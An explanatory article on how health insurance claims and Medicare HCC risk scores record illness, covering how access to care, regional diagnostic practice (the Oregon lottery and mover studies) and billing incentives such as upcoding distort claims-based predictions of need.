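# Healthcare use and spending as predictors of illness: how insurance claims measure access to care

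## What insurance claims record and how predictive models use them

An insurance claim is a bill that a doctor, hospital, pharmacy or other provider of care sends to a health insurer. It contains codes for the patient's diagnoses and the services received, with dates and amounts of money. Insurers collect claims to pay them, but researchers, hospitals and the insurers themselves also fit statistical models to the stored claims to predict who is ill, who will fall ill and who will need expensive care.

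The second use assumes that sicker people have more bills. This is often true, as it is for people with heart failure. But a claim records a disease only if the patient saw a clinician, the clinician looked for the disease and somebody entered the code, so two people with the same disease can have very different records. Most research on this problem comes from the United States, where insurance cover varies a great deal from person to person, and the effects may differ in size in countries with one national insurer. Much of it concerns Medicare, the federal insurance programme that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities.

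### From appointment to paid claim

A hypothetical 70-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes sees her family doctor in March. The doctor examines her, adjusts her medication, orders a blood test and writes notes. The doctor or a billing clerk then uses the notes to fill in a standard form. CMS's *Essential Claim Fields* explains each field on the form. The insurer checks that she was enrolled on the date of the visit, prices the service and pays.

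| Field | Entry for this visit (amounts invented) |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis codes | E11.9, type 2 diabetes without complications; I10, high blood pressure |
| Procedure code | 99213, office visit by an established patient |
| Date of service | 12 March |
| Place of service | 11, doctor's office |
| Provider | The doctor's national identification number |
| Amount billed | $180 |
| Amount allowed | $100 |
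| Amount paid | $80 by Medicare, $20 by the patient |

A claim lists diagnoses in order of priority. The paper form has room for 12, and CMS uses letters to link each billed service to the diagnosis that justified it. Claims record several dollar amounts because the price changes between billing and payment. CMS's *LDS Carrier Data Dictionary*, a guide to Medicare's files of doctors' bills, has separate entries for the doctor's submitted charge, the charge Medicare allowed, the patient's deductible and coinsurance, and the payment to the doctor. The submitted charge is only what the doctor asked for, so the allowed or paid amount is a better measure of spending.

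The laboratory sends its own claim, which shows that it measured her blood sugar but omits the result. Claims databases generally lack glucose and blood pressure readings, according to *The Power and Pitfalls of Big Data Research in Obstetrics and Gynecology*. *Value and Applicability of Large Administrative Healthcare Databases in Prosthetics and Orthotics* notes that a diagnosis code does not show how severe the condition is. A woman with well-controlled diabetes and a woman with dangerously high blood sugar can therefore have the same test code, and often the same diagnosis code, in their claims.

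Some fields in a claim are more reliable than others. ResDAC, a centre that helps researchers use Medicare data, says in *Strengths and Limitations of CMS Administrative Data in Research* (2021) that the fields insurers need to calculate payment are generally of higher quality than the rest. For an office visit in traditional Medicare, the procedure code determines the price. A fourth diagnosis usually doesn't affect the payment, and a busy office may leave it off.

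### From a year of claims to a prediction

To use claims in a model, an analyst takes everything a person's insurer paid for in a year and reduces it to one row of values. The woman's row might contain: diabetes, yes; office visits, 4; emergency visits, 0; fills of diabetes drugs, 11; spending, $2,900. Each of these is a feature, a variable that the model takes as input. Some datasets already include features like these. The list of Medicare variables from NCHS (2025), the US National Center for Health Statistics, includes yearly summaries of chronic conditions and of cost and use of care, alongside individual drug purchases and claim lines.

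Claims data count a person as having diabetes only if they have enough claims of the right kind within a set period. *Variable Definitions* lists four possible values for a disease flag like this in the Medicare summary files. The values show whether the person had enough claims for the disease and whether they had enough insurance coverage for an absence of claims to mean anything. The coverage condition identifies people who joined Medicare halfway through the year, but someone with diabetes who had coverage all year and never saw a doctor gets the same value as someone in good health.

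The analyst then needs a label, which is the outcome the model should predict, from a later period, such as the woman's total spending in the following year. With features and labels for a few hundred thousand people, a fitting procedure finds the weights that bring the predictions closest to the labels. The analyst can then apply those weights to this year's features to predict next year's outcomes. Medicare's scores follow this schedule. Under CMS's *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Risk Adjustment Implementation Information* (2026), the final scores for 2027 use diagnoses from visits in 2026, while the weights come from 2018 diagnoses and 2019 spending.

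Whether next year's spending is a good label depends on the job. For an insurer drawing up a budget it is the very thing of interest. For a hospital looking for its sickest patients it is a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for one nobody measured. (Features can be proxies as well: the diabetes flag stands in for diabetes.)

Analysts usually judge such a model by its calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual values among people with the same score. Suppose the model predicts $8,000 for each of 1,000 people, and their actual spending averages $8,000. The model is well calibrated overall at that score. But if the 500 who live in cities averaged $9,500 and the 500 in the countryside averaged $6,500, it is badly calibrated for both groups, and the errors cancel out in the overall average. CMS checks calibration with a predictive ratio, which is predicted spending divided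 by actual spending. Its *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026) treats a ratio between 0.90 and 1.10 as accurate. In this example, the ratio would be 0.84 for the city group and 1.23 for the rural group.

A calibration test compares a prediction only with the label. If the rural patients spent less because the nearest clinic had closed, a model that correctly predicted $6,500 for them would pass, however ill they were.

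### Need, access, utilisation and expenditure

That last case involves four quantities that are easy to confuse. Need is the illness a person has that care could help, whether or not anyone treated it. Access is the person's ability to obtain care. Utilisation is the care the person used, and expenditure is the money paid for it. Claims measure utilisation and expenditure directly, but they reflect need only to the extent that the person could obtain care.

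Carol and Denise, two more invented patients, have both had diabetes for ten years and have the same blood sugar and the same early nerve damage in their feet.

| | Carol | Denise |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Diabetes with nerve damage | Diabetes with nerve damage |
| Access | Clinic ten minutes away; copayments are no strain | Clinic an hour away, no car; puts off refills to save money |
| Utilisation | 4 visits, 4 blood tests, 1 eye examination, 12 drug fills | 1 visit, 1 blood test, 3 drug fills |
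| Diagnosis on claims | Diabetes with nerve damage | Diabetes without complications |
| Expenditure | $3,400 | $450 |

A model that measured need by spending would rate Carol's need far above Denise's. A model that used diagnoses would do somewhat better but still rate Carol the sicker of the two, because nobody examined Denise's feet. If Denise's untreated foot becomes infected the following year and she spends two weeks in hospital, her spending will be many times Carol's. Poor access can therefore lower spending for years and then raise it. Spending can also differ between patients who use the same services, because the same service costs more in some places than in others.

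The obstacles Denise faces are common. The US National Academies' *Health-Care Utilization as a Proxy in Disability Determination* (2018) examined whether the Social Security Administration could judge the severity of an impairment by a person's use of care. The National Academies committee said that use is influenced by the cost of care, the supply of providers who accept the patient's insurance, transport, language and income, according to ThirdAge's *New report Examines Social Security's Process for Determining Disability in Adults*. It considered hospital stays a more reliable indicator than other kinds of use, but only for some diseases. *The Medicare Advantage program* (2025), from MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, notes that people also differ in how inclined they are to use care, for reasons unrelated to their health, and that providers differ in how they practise.

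### Four uses of the predictions

The gap between need and spending matters most directly in care management. Care management programmes give chronically ill people extra help, such as specially trained nurses and additional primary-care appointments, to try to prevent complications. Places are limited, so insurers and hospitals rank patients by a predicted score and offer places to those at the top. Many have used predicted cost as the score. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, told Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that they use cost because it sums up a person's needs efficiently, is available in many data sets and requires no cleaning. His 2019 audit found that one widely used cost-based score was biased against Black patients.

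Hospitals also predict readmission, usually an unplanned return within 30 days of discharge. The features come from the stay and the months before it, and the label is whether a second hospital claim follows. A patient who gets worse at home and never comes back gets the same label as one who recovered.

In disease prediction, the label is a first diagnosis of a disease such as diabetes or cancer. Claims files may not go back far enough to show earlier diagnoses, so the analyst chooses a look-back period and treats a diagnosis as new if the person had no earlier code for it in that time. The model predicts whether a code will be recorded, which may happen years after the disease begins or not at all.

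Risk adjustment, the remaining use, involves the most money. By March 2024, half of all Medicare members, 33.9 million people, belonged to Medicare Advantage. In this program, private insurers provide Medicare benefits, and CMS pays them a monthly amount per member. If that amount were the same for everyone, an insurer would profit by attracting healthy people and lose money on the sick. Risk adjustment therefore raises the payment for members with high predicted costs and lowers it for the others.

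CMS's *Report to Congress* (2024) recounts the history of the method, which shows how much the results depend on which records are used. Before 2000 CMS adjusted only for age, sex and a few other personal characteristics, so it paid no more for a sick woman of 70 than for a healthy one. From 2000 it also used the most serious diagnosis from any hospital stay in the previous year. Only illnesses that led to an admission counted, so an insurer whose doctors kept people with diabetes out of hospital appeared to have healthier members and received less. In 2004 CMS introduced the model it still uses in revised form, which added diagnoses from doctors' offices and outpatient clinics.

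### How the HCC risk score works

That model produces the HCC risk score, named after its Hierarchical Condition Categories. It sorts some 74,000 diagnosis codes into 266 categories of related disease, of which 115 affect payment. CMS leaves out vague symptoms, passing complaints and conditions whose coding varies too much from one doctor to the next. Within a family of related diseases only the most severe counts, so a heart attack displaces angina. Unrelated diseases add up:

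Risk score = weight for age and sex + weights for each condition + extra weights for certain combinations

CMS works through the case of a hypothetical man of 74 on a low income who has diabetes with complications, heart failure and a recent heart attack. The weights are illustrative, since they differ between groups of members and change when CMS revises the model:

0.626 (man aged 70–74) + 0.186 (diabetes) + 0.406 (heart failure) + 0.493 (heart attack) + 0.183 (diabetes and heart failure together) = 1.894

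An average member scores 1.0, so CMS expects this man to cost 1.894 times the average, or $19,703 against about $10,403. His angina adds nothing because the heart attack outranks it, and his cough and sprained wrist add nothing because their categories do not affect payment. (The model also adds weight for sheer number of conditions, but for people living at home that starts at five.)

If no clinician had recorded the man's heart failure, he would lose both its own weight and the weight for the combination, and his score would drop to 1.305. The prediction would fall by $6,125 even though his heart was in the same state. The score also depends on the kind of contact, because CMS accepts only diagnoses from face-to-face encounters. From the middle of 2027, its scores will leave out diagnoses from audio-only appointments. A member who spoke to doctors only by telephone would then get a score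 based only on age, sex and similar characteristics.

CMS adjusts the raw score twice before using it to set the payment, as American Action Forum's *Primer* explains. It first divides the score by a factor, 1.079 for 2027, that keeps the average in traditional Medicare at 1.0. It then subtracts 5.9 percent because Medicare Advantage insurers, who earn more for each additional diagnosis, record more of them. The man's score of 1.894 becomes about 1.65, so an insurer with a base rate of $1,000 a month would receive about $1,650 a month for him.

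### Why analysts rely on claims

Claims cover far more people than a survey could. Medicare alone had about 67 million members in January 2024. South Korea's claims database represents the entire population, according to *The effect of the look-back period for estimating incidence using administrative data*. *Scoping review*, a survey of research on psychotherapy for children in Germany, reports that statutory insurers there hold billing records for around 90 percent of residents. Patients don't have to agree to take part, which avoids volunteer bias. Claims also use standardized codes, are fairly cheap to obtain, and record a patient's care across hospital systems, unlike a single hospital's records.

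Claims also predict spending well for groups, but only modestly for individuals. The current HCC model explains between 12 and 19 percent of the variation in spending from person to person, depending on the group of members, while the method used before 2000 explained less than 1 percent. CMS argues that risk adjustment only has to be right on average across large groups, where overestimates for some members offset underestimates for others, and it finds that the model predicts well by that standard at all levels of risk. The model still somewhat overestimates costs for the members with the highest predictions and underestimates them for those with the lowest, who CMS notes tend to use few services.

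## How access and local practice decide which illnesses are recorded

Carol and Denise have the same nerve damage in their feet, but only Carol's appears in the claims. Contact, testing and coding each have some chance of failing. For a person who has the illness, the chance of a code in a given year is therefore a product:

Chance of a code = chance of contact × chance of testing, given contact × chance of a recorded diagnosis, given testing

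"Testing" covers anything that could reveal the illness, from a blood test or a scan to a few questions about memory. Suppose Carol has a 0.95 chance of seeing a suitable clinician this year, a 0.97 chance that the clinician then examines her feet, and a 0.98 chance that the examination leads to the right code. Denise lives an hour from the clinic and has one appointment to cover everything, so her chances at the same three steps are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90.

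Carol: 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98 ≈ 0.90

Denise: 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 0.50

Half the people in Denise's position would have no code, compared with one in ten in Carol's, even though none of Denise's three chances looks very low. Fixing a single step wouldn't close the gap. If Denise had Carol's chance of contact but kept her own chances at the other two steps, her chance of having a code would be 0.68.

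The chance that a case gets recorded also affects what a missing code means. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 people like Carol have nerve damage, the same is true of people like Denise, and nobody gets the code by mistake. Among 1,000 people like Carol, about 10 of the 910 without a code have the disease, or about 1 percent. Among 1,000 people like Denise, about 50 of the 950 without a code have it, or about 5 percent.

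The formula does not account for illness itself raising the chance of contact. Pain and breathlessness bring people to a doctor, so mild and silent disease goes unrecorded more often than severe disease. The formula also ignores incorrect codes. A score like the HCC counts only one year's diagnoses, so each disease must be recorded again each year, starting in January, and an incurable disease can drop out of a person's score because she missed an appointment.

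### Insurance and diagnosis in Oregon

Comparing insured people with uninsured people is a poor way to measure how access affects diagnosis, because people who expect to need care try harder to get insurance. A 2008 lottery in Oregon allowed a better comparison. The state had a limited number of places for adults in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, so it drew about 30,000 names from a waiting list of almost 90,000 and let those people apply for coverage.

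About two years later, for *The Oregon Experiment*, Baicker, Taubman and colleagues (2013) interviewed 12,229 people around Portland, roughly half of them lottery winners. They asked about diagnoses and doctor visits, listed each person's medicines, and took dried blood spots to measure glycated haemoglobin, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous few months. The blood test measured illness whether or not the person had seen a doctor.

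Many lottery winners never enrolled, and some losers got Medicaid by other routes, so winning raised the chance of having Medicaid by only 24 percentage points. The researchers multiplied the differences between winners and losers by about four to estimate the effect of coverage itself, assuming that the lottery affected people only by giving them Medicaid.

| Outcome | Lottery losers | Estimated change with Medicaid |
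|---|---|---|
| Office visits in the past year | 5.5 | +2.7 |
| Cholesterol test in the past year | 27.2% | +14.6 points |
| Diabetes diagnosis since the lottery | 1.1% | +3.8 points |
| Takes diabetes medicine | 6.4% | +5.4 points |
| Blood sugar in the diabetic range | 5.1% | −0.9 points (not significant) |
| Depression diagnosis since the lottery | 4.8% | +3.8 points |
| Positive screening test for depression | 30.0% | −9.2 points |

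New diabetes diagnoses more than quadrupled, while the share of people with blood sugar in the diabetic range did not detectably change. The lottery made the two groups equally ill on average at the start, and there is no evidence that Medicaid causes diabetes. The extra diagnoses most likely came from more contact with health care and more testing. Depression diagnoses rose by about 80 percent, even though the share of people who screened positive for depression fell by 30 percent. An analyst with only the diagnoses might have concluded that Medicaid was making people depressed.

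The experiment is limited as evidence about claims because participants reported their own diagnoses and the researchers had not planned in advance to analyse them. The blood sugar estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 4.4 points to a rise of 2.6. Baicker and colleagues calculated that the extra diabetes medicine should have lowered average glycated haemoglobin by only 0.05 percentage points, far too little for a study of this size to detect, so treatment may have helped people a little without the study showing it.

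Coverage did not clearly raise every kind of diagnosis. The estimated increases for high blood pressure and high cholesterol, about 2 percentage points each, could be due to chance, although many more people had their cholesterol tested. Hattab, Doherty and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity within the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment*, reanalysed the data with newer methods and found overall effects broadly in line with earlier work. These results cover only poor adults in one American state who wanted insurance and had held it for 17 months on average.

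### People who put off care

Denise already has Medicare, so winning an insurance lottery would not help her. Her obstacles are distance and copayments, which claims do not record. Zink, Luan and Chen (2024) studied such obstacles directly in *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance*, using data from All of Us. Volunteers in this US government research programme answer surveys and can share their electronic health records. Of 134,513 participants, 43 percent reported trouble affording care in the previous year and 35 percent had delayed it. The researchers compared these two overlapping groups with participants who reported neither problem.

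The researchers checked participants' health records for 37 conditions that participants said they had. For 29 of the 37, the condition was missing significantly more often from the records of people with poor access. Among people who reported high blood pressure, it was missing for 47 percent of those with poor access and 41 percent of those with good access. For depression, the figures were 64 and 60 percent. After adjusting for age, people with poor access were also more likely to report 14 of the 15 most common conditions, so the group with less complete records was the less healthy one.

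In a regression that compared like conditions, poor access lowered the chance that a self-reported condition appeared in the record by 1 percentage point over the record's whole length and by 2 points over the past year, which is as far back as many predictive models look. These differences are small compared with the amount missing for everybody. The records come from participating clinics and, unlike claims, miss care a person received elsewhere. Zink and colleagues also treated patients' own reports as the truth, and patients can be wrong.

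The researchers then trained a model on the health records to predict who would get a first record of type 2 diabetes within two years. It flagged 66 percent of the new cases among people with good access, 58 percent among those who had trouble affording care and 57 percent among those who had delayed it. When the researchers added conditions that participants had reported themselves, the figure for people who had trouble affording care rose to 69 percent, which suggests that missing information had caused much of the shortfall.

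This result is less secure than the one about missing conditions. Only about 310 of the 52,046 people in the analysis (0.6 percent), across all groups, got a diabetes record. The groups also did not differ significantly on a broader measure of how well the model ranked people. The label was a recorded diagnosis, so the test could not show whether the model had missed people with undiagnosed diabetes.

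The COVID-19 pandemic kept both sick and healthy people away from clinics. Better Medicare Alliance's *The Impact of COVID-19 on Medicare Advantage Risk Scores and Payment* reports that Medicare Advantage claims were 66 percent lower in April 2020 than a year earlier, and 61 percent lower in May and June. The alliance, which campaigns for Medicare Advantage, commissioned the figures from the consultancy Avalere. Avalere (2020) noted that 21 percent of people in traditional Medicare said they were going without care for conditions other than COVID-19, and warned that fewer visits would give providers fewer chances to code diagnoses.

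Chronic disease cannot have fallen by two-thirds in a month. But Avalere counted claims and projected the effect on diagnoses. It didn't measure illness, and patients had the rest of the year to make up missed visits. In its March report, MedPAC (2022) said that some insurers feared losing diagnoses, and that the effect on their 2021 revenue was not yet known. The pandemic figures therefore support the first link of the chain, but they don't show how many diagnosis codes went unrecorded because of missed visits.

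### Why researchers study patients who move

The later steps in recording an illness depend more on clinicians, whose practices vary a great deal from place to place. *Sources of Geographic Variation in Health Care* (Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams, 2014) reports that Medicare spent an average of $14,423 per person in Miami in 2010 and $7,819 in Minneapolis, after adjusting for age, sex and race. People in Miami also have more diagnoses on their claims. They may be sicker, or their doctors may order more tests and record more of what they find. Comparing the two cities cannot separate these explanations, because they have different patients as well as different doctors.

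Researchers can separate the effects of patients' health from those of local medical practice by studying people who move between cities. A woman on Medicare who moves from Minneapolis to Miami has the same diseases but different doctors, and her insurance rules stay much the same.

Suppose the average HCC score is 1.20 in one region and 1.00 in another. If the whole gap of 0.20 comes from illness, people who move from the low-scoring region to the high-scoring one will keep their old scores. If it all comes from local practice, their scores will rise by 0.20. A rise of 0.10 would mean that half the gap comes from local practice.

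Moving may itself affect the record, perhaps because a new doctor takes a full history. Researchers separate this effect from the effect of place by comparing moves in opposite directions. For example, scores might rise by 0.13 for people who move to areas that record more illness and fall by 0.07 for people who move to areas that record less. The effect of place is then half the difference between the two changes, (0.13 + 0.07) / 2 = 0.10, and the effect of moving is the remaining 0.03.

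### What happened to their diagnoses

In *Regional Variations in Diagnostic Practices*, Song, Skinner and colleagues (2010) divided the United States into 306 hospital referral regions, the areas within which people generally travel for major hospital care. They ranked the regions into quintiles by how much Medicare spent on people in their last six months of life, at standard national prices. People that close to death are very ill everywhere, so the ranking should mostly reflect how intensively local doctors practise. The researchers then followed 51,914 people who moved between 2001 and 2003, from two years before the move to three years after.

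Before moving, people from the same quintile had mostly similar numbers of diagnoses and similar HCC scores, regardless of where they were going. Afterwards they diverged. Among people who started in the least intensive quintile, the number of serious chronic conditions on record rose by 62 percent for those who moved within it and by 101 percent for those who moved to a more intensive one. Counts rose in every group, partly because people got older. Laboratory tests rose by 24 percent in the first group and 74 percent in the second, as we would expect if more testing were producing the extra diagnoses.

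Each step up in quintile added 5.9 percent to a person's HCC score. By the end of the study, people who had moved to the most intensive regions had scores 19 percent higher than those who had moved to the least intensive ones. Death rates in the year after the move were the same for people who moved up and those who moved down, so the people who moved up were unlikely to have been sicker.

Finkelstein and colleagues applied the same idea to a 20 percent sample of Medicare members from 1998 to 2008. They modeled the health recorded in claims as the sum of one part that depends on the patient and another that depends on the place. When patients moved, their number of recorded chronic conditions immediately changed by about half the difference between the old and new regions. For other measures of health, the patient part accounted for 40 to 50 percent of the regional variation.

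Their results for different kinds of care also fit the chain. Patients accounted for 71 percent of the difference between high- and low-use regions in whether people visited an emergency department, which patients largely decide for themselves, but only 9 percent of the difference in diagnostic tests, which doctors order.

In a later article, *Adjusting Risk Adjustment*, Finkelstein, Gentzkow and colleagues (2017) also attributed half of the geographic variation in measured health to local diagnostic practice, and estimated how far each region's HCC scores were off. Miami's average score needed the largest reduction, 13 percent, and the score for St. Paul, Minnesota, needed the largest increase, 10 percent. Doctors generally diagnosed more readily in the Northeast and South than in the West and Midwest. These estimates can also serve as correction factors, which a later section discusses.

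### What the mover studies assume

The design allows movers to differ from people who stay put, and it allows health to change around the time of a move. It fails if those changes differ by destination. Suppose people whose hearts are failing tend to move to regions with famous hospitals, while healthy people move to quiet places with few doctors. Scores would then rise because of illness when people moved to intensive regions, and the method would wrongly attribute the rise to local practice.

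Finkelstein and colleagues looked for such patterns in several ways. Before people moved, their recorded health showed no meaningful trend toward the level typical of their destination. Such a trend would be expected if people moved because they were gradually getting sicker. The researchers tested the method most thoroughly on use of care, and those results stayed similar when they excluded moves to Florida, Arizona and California, where many Americans retire. These checks would still miss a sudden illness that both caused the move and determined its direction.

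The method also assumes that a place changes everyone's record by about the same proportion, so that changes in movers' records indicate what would happen to others. Both research teams had to leave people out. Song and colleagues identified 255,264 movers but analysed only a fifth of them, after excluding those who died within three years, moved again, joined a private plan or got much of their care outside their home region. If intensive treatment kept very sick people alive, more of them would remain in the sample in regions that treat patients more intensively, raising the average score there. The similar death rates suggest that this effect was small.

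The studies also measure more than local practice. The effect of place they estimate includes everything that changes when a person moves from one region to another, such as the distance to a clinic and the wait for an appointment. Some of that effect may therefore come from differences in access, the first link in the chain.

It is also unclear whether doctors in intensive regions find more disease or mainly record more of it. Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams (2016) argue that they mainly record more, in an appendix to the published version of *Sources of Geographic Variation in Health Care*. A woman diagnosed with diabetes in Miami still knows she has it after she moves to Minneapolis. If discovery were the main cause, recorded illness should therefore rise more when patients move to intensive regions than it falls when they move to less intensive ones. The changes were about equal, which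 suggests that the difference arises mainly in recording, the last step, where payment rules matter most.

The counts in the 2010 study point somewhat the other way. Among people who started in the middle quintile, recorded conditions rose by 85 percent for those who moved to a higher quintile, 60 percent for those who moved within the same quintile, and 65 percent for those who moved to a lower one. New doctors may have carried over earlier diagnoses for the people who moved down, which could explain why their increase was no smaller than that of people who stayed in the same quintile. The comparison is only suggestive, because the groups were small and started from slightly different levels.

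### Why a region that diagnoses more looks both sicker and better at treatment

In a 2011 study, H. Gilbert Welch and colleagues at Dartmouth examined how regional differences in diagnosis affect death rates. They counted nine serious chronic conditions, including cancer, heart failure and dementia, among 5.2 million people in traditional Medicare. The average number of conditions per person ranged from 0.58 in Grand Junction, Colorado, to 1.23 in Miami. PNHP's *Lowering mortality by adding more diagnoses (a game)* (2011) reproduces the findings.

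The Incidental Economist's *Are you really sicker?*, discussing the study, points out that many more people in Miami should die if they really had twice as much serious disease. Welch's team found that people with the same number of recorded conditions were less likely to die in regions where diagnosis was more common. Among people with one condition, 51 per 1,000 died in the fifth of regions with the lowest diagnosis rates, compared with 38 per 1,000 in the fifth with the highest. Among people with three conditions, the death rates were 168 and 137 per 1,000.

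This pattern can arise even when health and treatment are the same across regions. Suppose two regions each have 10,000 people. In each, 400 people have severe heart failure, of whom 40 die during the year, and 600 have mild heart failure, of whom 12 die. Doctors in both regions recognise every severe case, but doctors in one region find more of the mild cases.

| | Region that diagnoses less | Region that diagnoses more |
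|---|---|---|
| Severe cases with a diagnosis | 400 | 400 |
| Mild cases with a diagnosis | 100 | 500 |
| Heart failure patients on record | 500 | 900 |
| Deaths among them | 42 | 50 |
| Death rate on record | 84 per 1,000 | 56 per 1,000 |

Fifty-two people with heart failure die in each region, but the second region records 80 percent more patients with the condition. The additional patients have mild cases and rarely die, so they lower the death rate among recorded patients. As a result, the second region appears to have more heart failure and to treat it far better.

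The death rate among people without a diagnosis also falls, because the people with mild cases were the sickest in that group. If 1 percent of the 9,000 people without heart failure die, the death rate among everyone without a diagnosis is 10.5 per 1,000 in the first region and 10.1 in the second. Epidemiologists call this the Will Rogers phenomenon, after the comedian's joke that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states.

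Extra diagnoses can also distort hospital ratings. A rating usually compares the number of deaths that occurred with the number expected from the patients' diagnoses, so every extra diagnosis raises the expected number and makes the hospital look better. Song and colleagues estimated that the 19 percent difference in HCC scores between the regions with the most and least intensive medical practice would make risk-adjusted death rates look 15 percent lower in the most intensive regions.

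Welch's figures could also mean that doctors in regions with more diagnoses catch disease early and keep patients alive. A comparison of regions at one moment cannot rule that out. The study of movers is better evidence, and it found no sign after three years that people who had moved to intensive regions survived longer. But the researchers had not set out to measure the benefits of diagnosis, and they cautioned against concluding that there are none.

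### Dementia

Local practice can strongly affect whether dementia is recorded. The disease develops slowly, families may mistake its early signs for ordinary ageing, and routine blood tests don't detect it, so a diagnosis depends on someone deciding to look for it. *Regional variation in diagnostic intensity of dementia among older U.S. adults* (2024), led by Julie Bynum of the University of Michigan, used Medicare claims for 4.8 million people to measure the share who received a first dementia diagnosis in each of the 306 regions. That share ranged from 1.7 to 5.4 percent, according to MDedge's *Wide Regional Variation in Dementia Risk Across the United States*.

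Part of that threefold range reflects real differences in risk. The researchers estimated how many new cases each region should have, given its population, risk factors such as smoking and diabetes, and how intensively its doctors practise in general. They compared this estimate with the number of cases doctors diagnosed. After the adjustment, a person in one region could still be twice as likely to be diagnosed as a person in another, according to Medical Economics (2024). Bynum said that differences in health care practice, patients' knowledge and how readily people seek care could all contribute.

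This method is weaker than following movers, because it attributes whatever the adjustment leaves out to diagnostic intensity. Surveys show that rates of illness do vary between regions. *The role of educational attainment and quality in U.S. regional variation*, which used survey respondents aged 65 and over instead of insurance claims, put the prevalence of dementia at 9 percent in the South and 7 percent in the rest of the country. Older Southerners also had less schooling, which researchers have long linked to dementia.

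England, where a national health service covers everyone, has regional differences too. *A national survey of dementia diagnosis and care in English memory services* reports that the diagnosis rate, the share of people thought to have dementia who have a diagnosis, ranged from 61 percent in the South West to 70 percent in the North West. Even with universal coverage, about a third of people thought to have dementia had no diagnosis. The three regions with the highest rates had the most memory-clinic staff for their older population. But the Midlands, with the fewest staff, had a higher rate than the South West, and in a statistical model only an area's region and how rural it was predicted its rate. The gap between regions looks modest by American standards, although averages for seven large regions tend to differ less than averages for 306 small ones.

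### How much of the variation is illness

Recorded diagnoses are still a strong indicator of who is ill. In Welch's data, the death rate was 16 per 1,000 among people with no recorded condition, 45 among those with one, 93 among those with two and 154 among those with three. The pattern held in every kind of region, and people with three conditions died at more than three times the rate of people with one both where doctors diagnosed least and where they diagnosed most. A count of diagnoses is therefore a fairly good guide to which of two neighbours is sicker, but a worse one for comparing someone in Miami with someone in Grand Junction.

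Diagnosing more people can also uncover disease that matters. In Oregon, people who gained coverage were more likely to take diabetes medicine and less likely to be depressed. Song and colleagues could not check whether each new diagnosis was correct, but thought at least some of the additional testing had uncovered real conditions.

Finkelstein and colleagues found that places with sicker people also tend to have doctors who diagnose more readily, so the records exaggerate real regional differences in health. Their example is McAllen and El Paso, two Texas cities known nationally for their very different Medicare spending. Patients in McAllen are 25 percent sicker than those in El Paso on raw HCC scores, and 15 percent sicker after correction for diagnostic practice.

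The 2014 study estimated how much of the regional variation in the use of care comes from illness. It calculated how much of the gap in use between above-average and below-average regions could be explained by each of four claims-based measures of health. It did this before and after removing the part of each measure that is due to the region itself.

| Measure of health | Share of the gap explained, as recorded | After removing the local part |
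|---|---|---|
| HCC score | 44% | 22% |
| Charlson index, a weighted count of diagnoses designed to predict death | 48% | 24% |
| Count of 10 serious chronic conditions | 48% | 26% |
| Count of 27 chronic conditions | 79% | 37% |

On these estimates, illness explains about a fifth to two-fifths of the regional gap in use of care, roughly half of what the raw records suggest. Differences between patients account for 47 percent of the gap, including illness. The rest of the patients' share comes from preferences, knowledge and aspects of health that claims do not capture. But Finkelstein and colleagues cite the economist Louise Sheiner, who argued in 2014 that differences between patients may explain most or all of the variation.

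The corrected figures may still attribute too much to illness. A man who likes to see his doctor every month will receive more diagnoses than an equally ill man who stays at home. Because he keeps this habit wherever he moves, the mover studies count his extra diagnoses as worse health.

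## How billing rules and coding software change the record

A disease that a doctor has found is more likely to appear on the claim if someone earns money by recording it. Extra diagnoses rarely change what a family doctor earns for a visit in traditional Medicare, but they can raise the payment to a Medicare Advantage insurer. For the 74-year-old man in the earlier example, a heart failure code raised predicted spending by $6,125 a year, so the insurer has a financial reason to look for codes that his doctors left out.

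Hospitals also have an incentive to record more diagnoses. Insurers mostly pay them a fixed amount per admission, based on the patient's diagnosis-related group (DRG), and many of these groups have a higher-priced tier for patients with complications. Suppose an insurer pays $15,000 for a bowel operation and $20,000 for the same operation with a complication. If the patient's blood count falls after surgery, a code for anaemia could add $5,000 to the hospital's payment even if nobody treats the anaemia.

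For office visits, the doctor chooses a billing code based on how complex the decisions were or how long the visit took. The doctor who saw the woman with diabetes in the first section billed her visit as 99213. If the doctor had documented a more complex decision, the code would have been 99214, which pays slightly more.

### Four reasons for an extra code

Coding intensity is the number and severity of the codes that equally ill patients receive. It can rise for legitimate or criminal reasons when, for example, a hospital starts to record anaemia in more women after childbirth.

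| Reason for the extra code | What happened to the woman |
|---|---|
| Fuller documentation | She lost a lot of blood and had a transfusion. In earlier years, coders would have left the anaemia off the claim. |
| Generous reading | Her blood count was slightly low, as it often is after a birth. Some doctors would call this anaemia and others wouldn't. |
| No supporting care | One laboratory value was below the threshold, so software suggested the diagnosis. Nobody treated or monitored it. |
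| Fraud | Her blood count was normal, and the hospital knew it. |

All four women have the same diagnosis code on their claims. An auditor who reads their charts can find the woman with the normal blood count, but proving fraud also requires evidence of what the hospital knew. People often call all of this "upcoding", sometimes even the fuller documentation, which is one reason insurers and hospitals misunderstand each other.

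Fuller documentation makes a diagnosis code a better measure of illness, but applying the code more generously or recording it without related care does not. Generous coding adds mild cases, so the average patient with the code is less sick than before. A code recorded without related care may be accurate, but it no longer indicates that the patient needed care.

### How much more Medicare Advantage insurers record

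*Upcoding* (Geruso and Layton, 2020) studied the average risk score of everyone on Medicare in a county. People choose between Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare, so a difference in average scores between the two groups could reflect their health as well as how they were coded. Between 2006 and 2011, Medicare Advantage gained members faster in some counties than in others. If a person's score were the same in either program, people could switch without changing the county's average. But if the same people scored 10 percent higher in Medicare Advantage, the average would rise by about 1 percent each time another tenth of the county's Medicare members switched to it.

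Counties' average risk scores rose as private plans grew. Geruso and Layton concluded that members of private plans had risk scores 6 to 16 percent higher than they would have had in traditional Medicare. Their method assumes that people's health was not also worsening in the counties where private plans were growing. The estimate covers all differences in coding, including real diseases that doctors in traditional Medicare had no financial reason to record.

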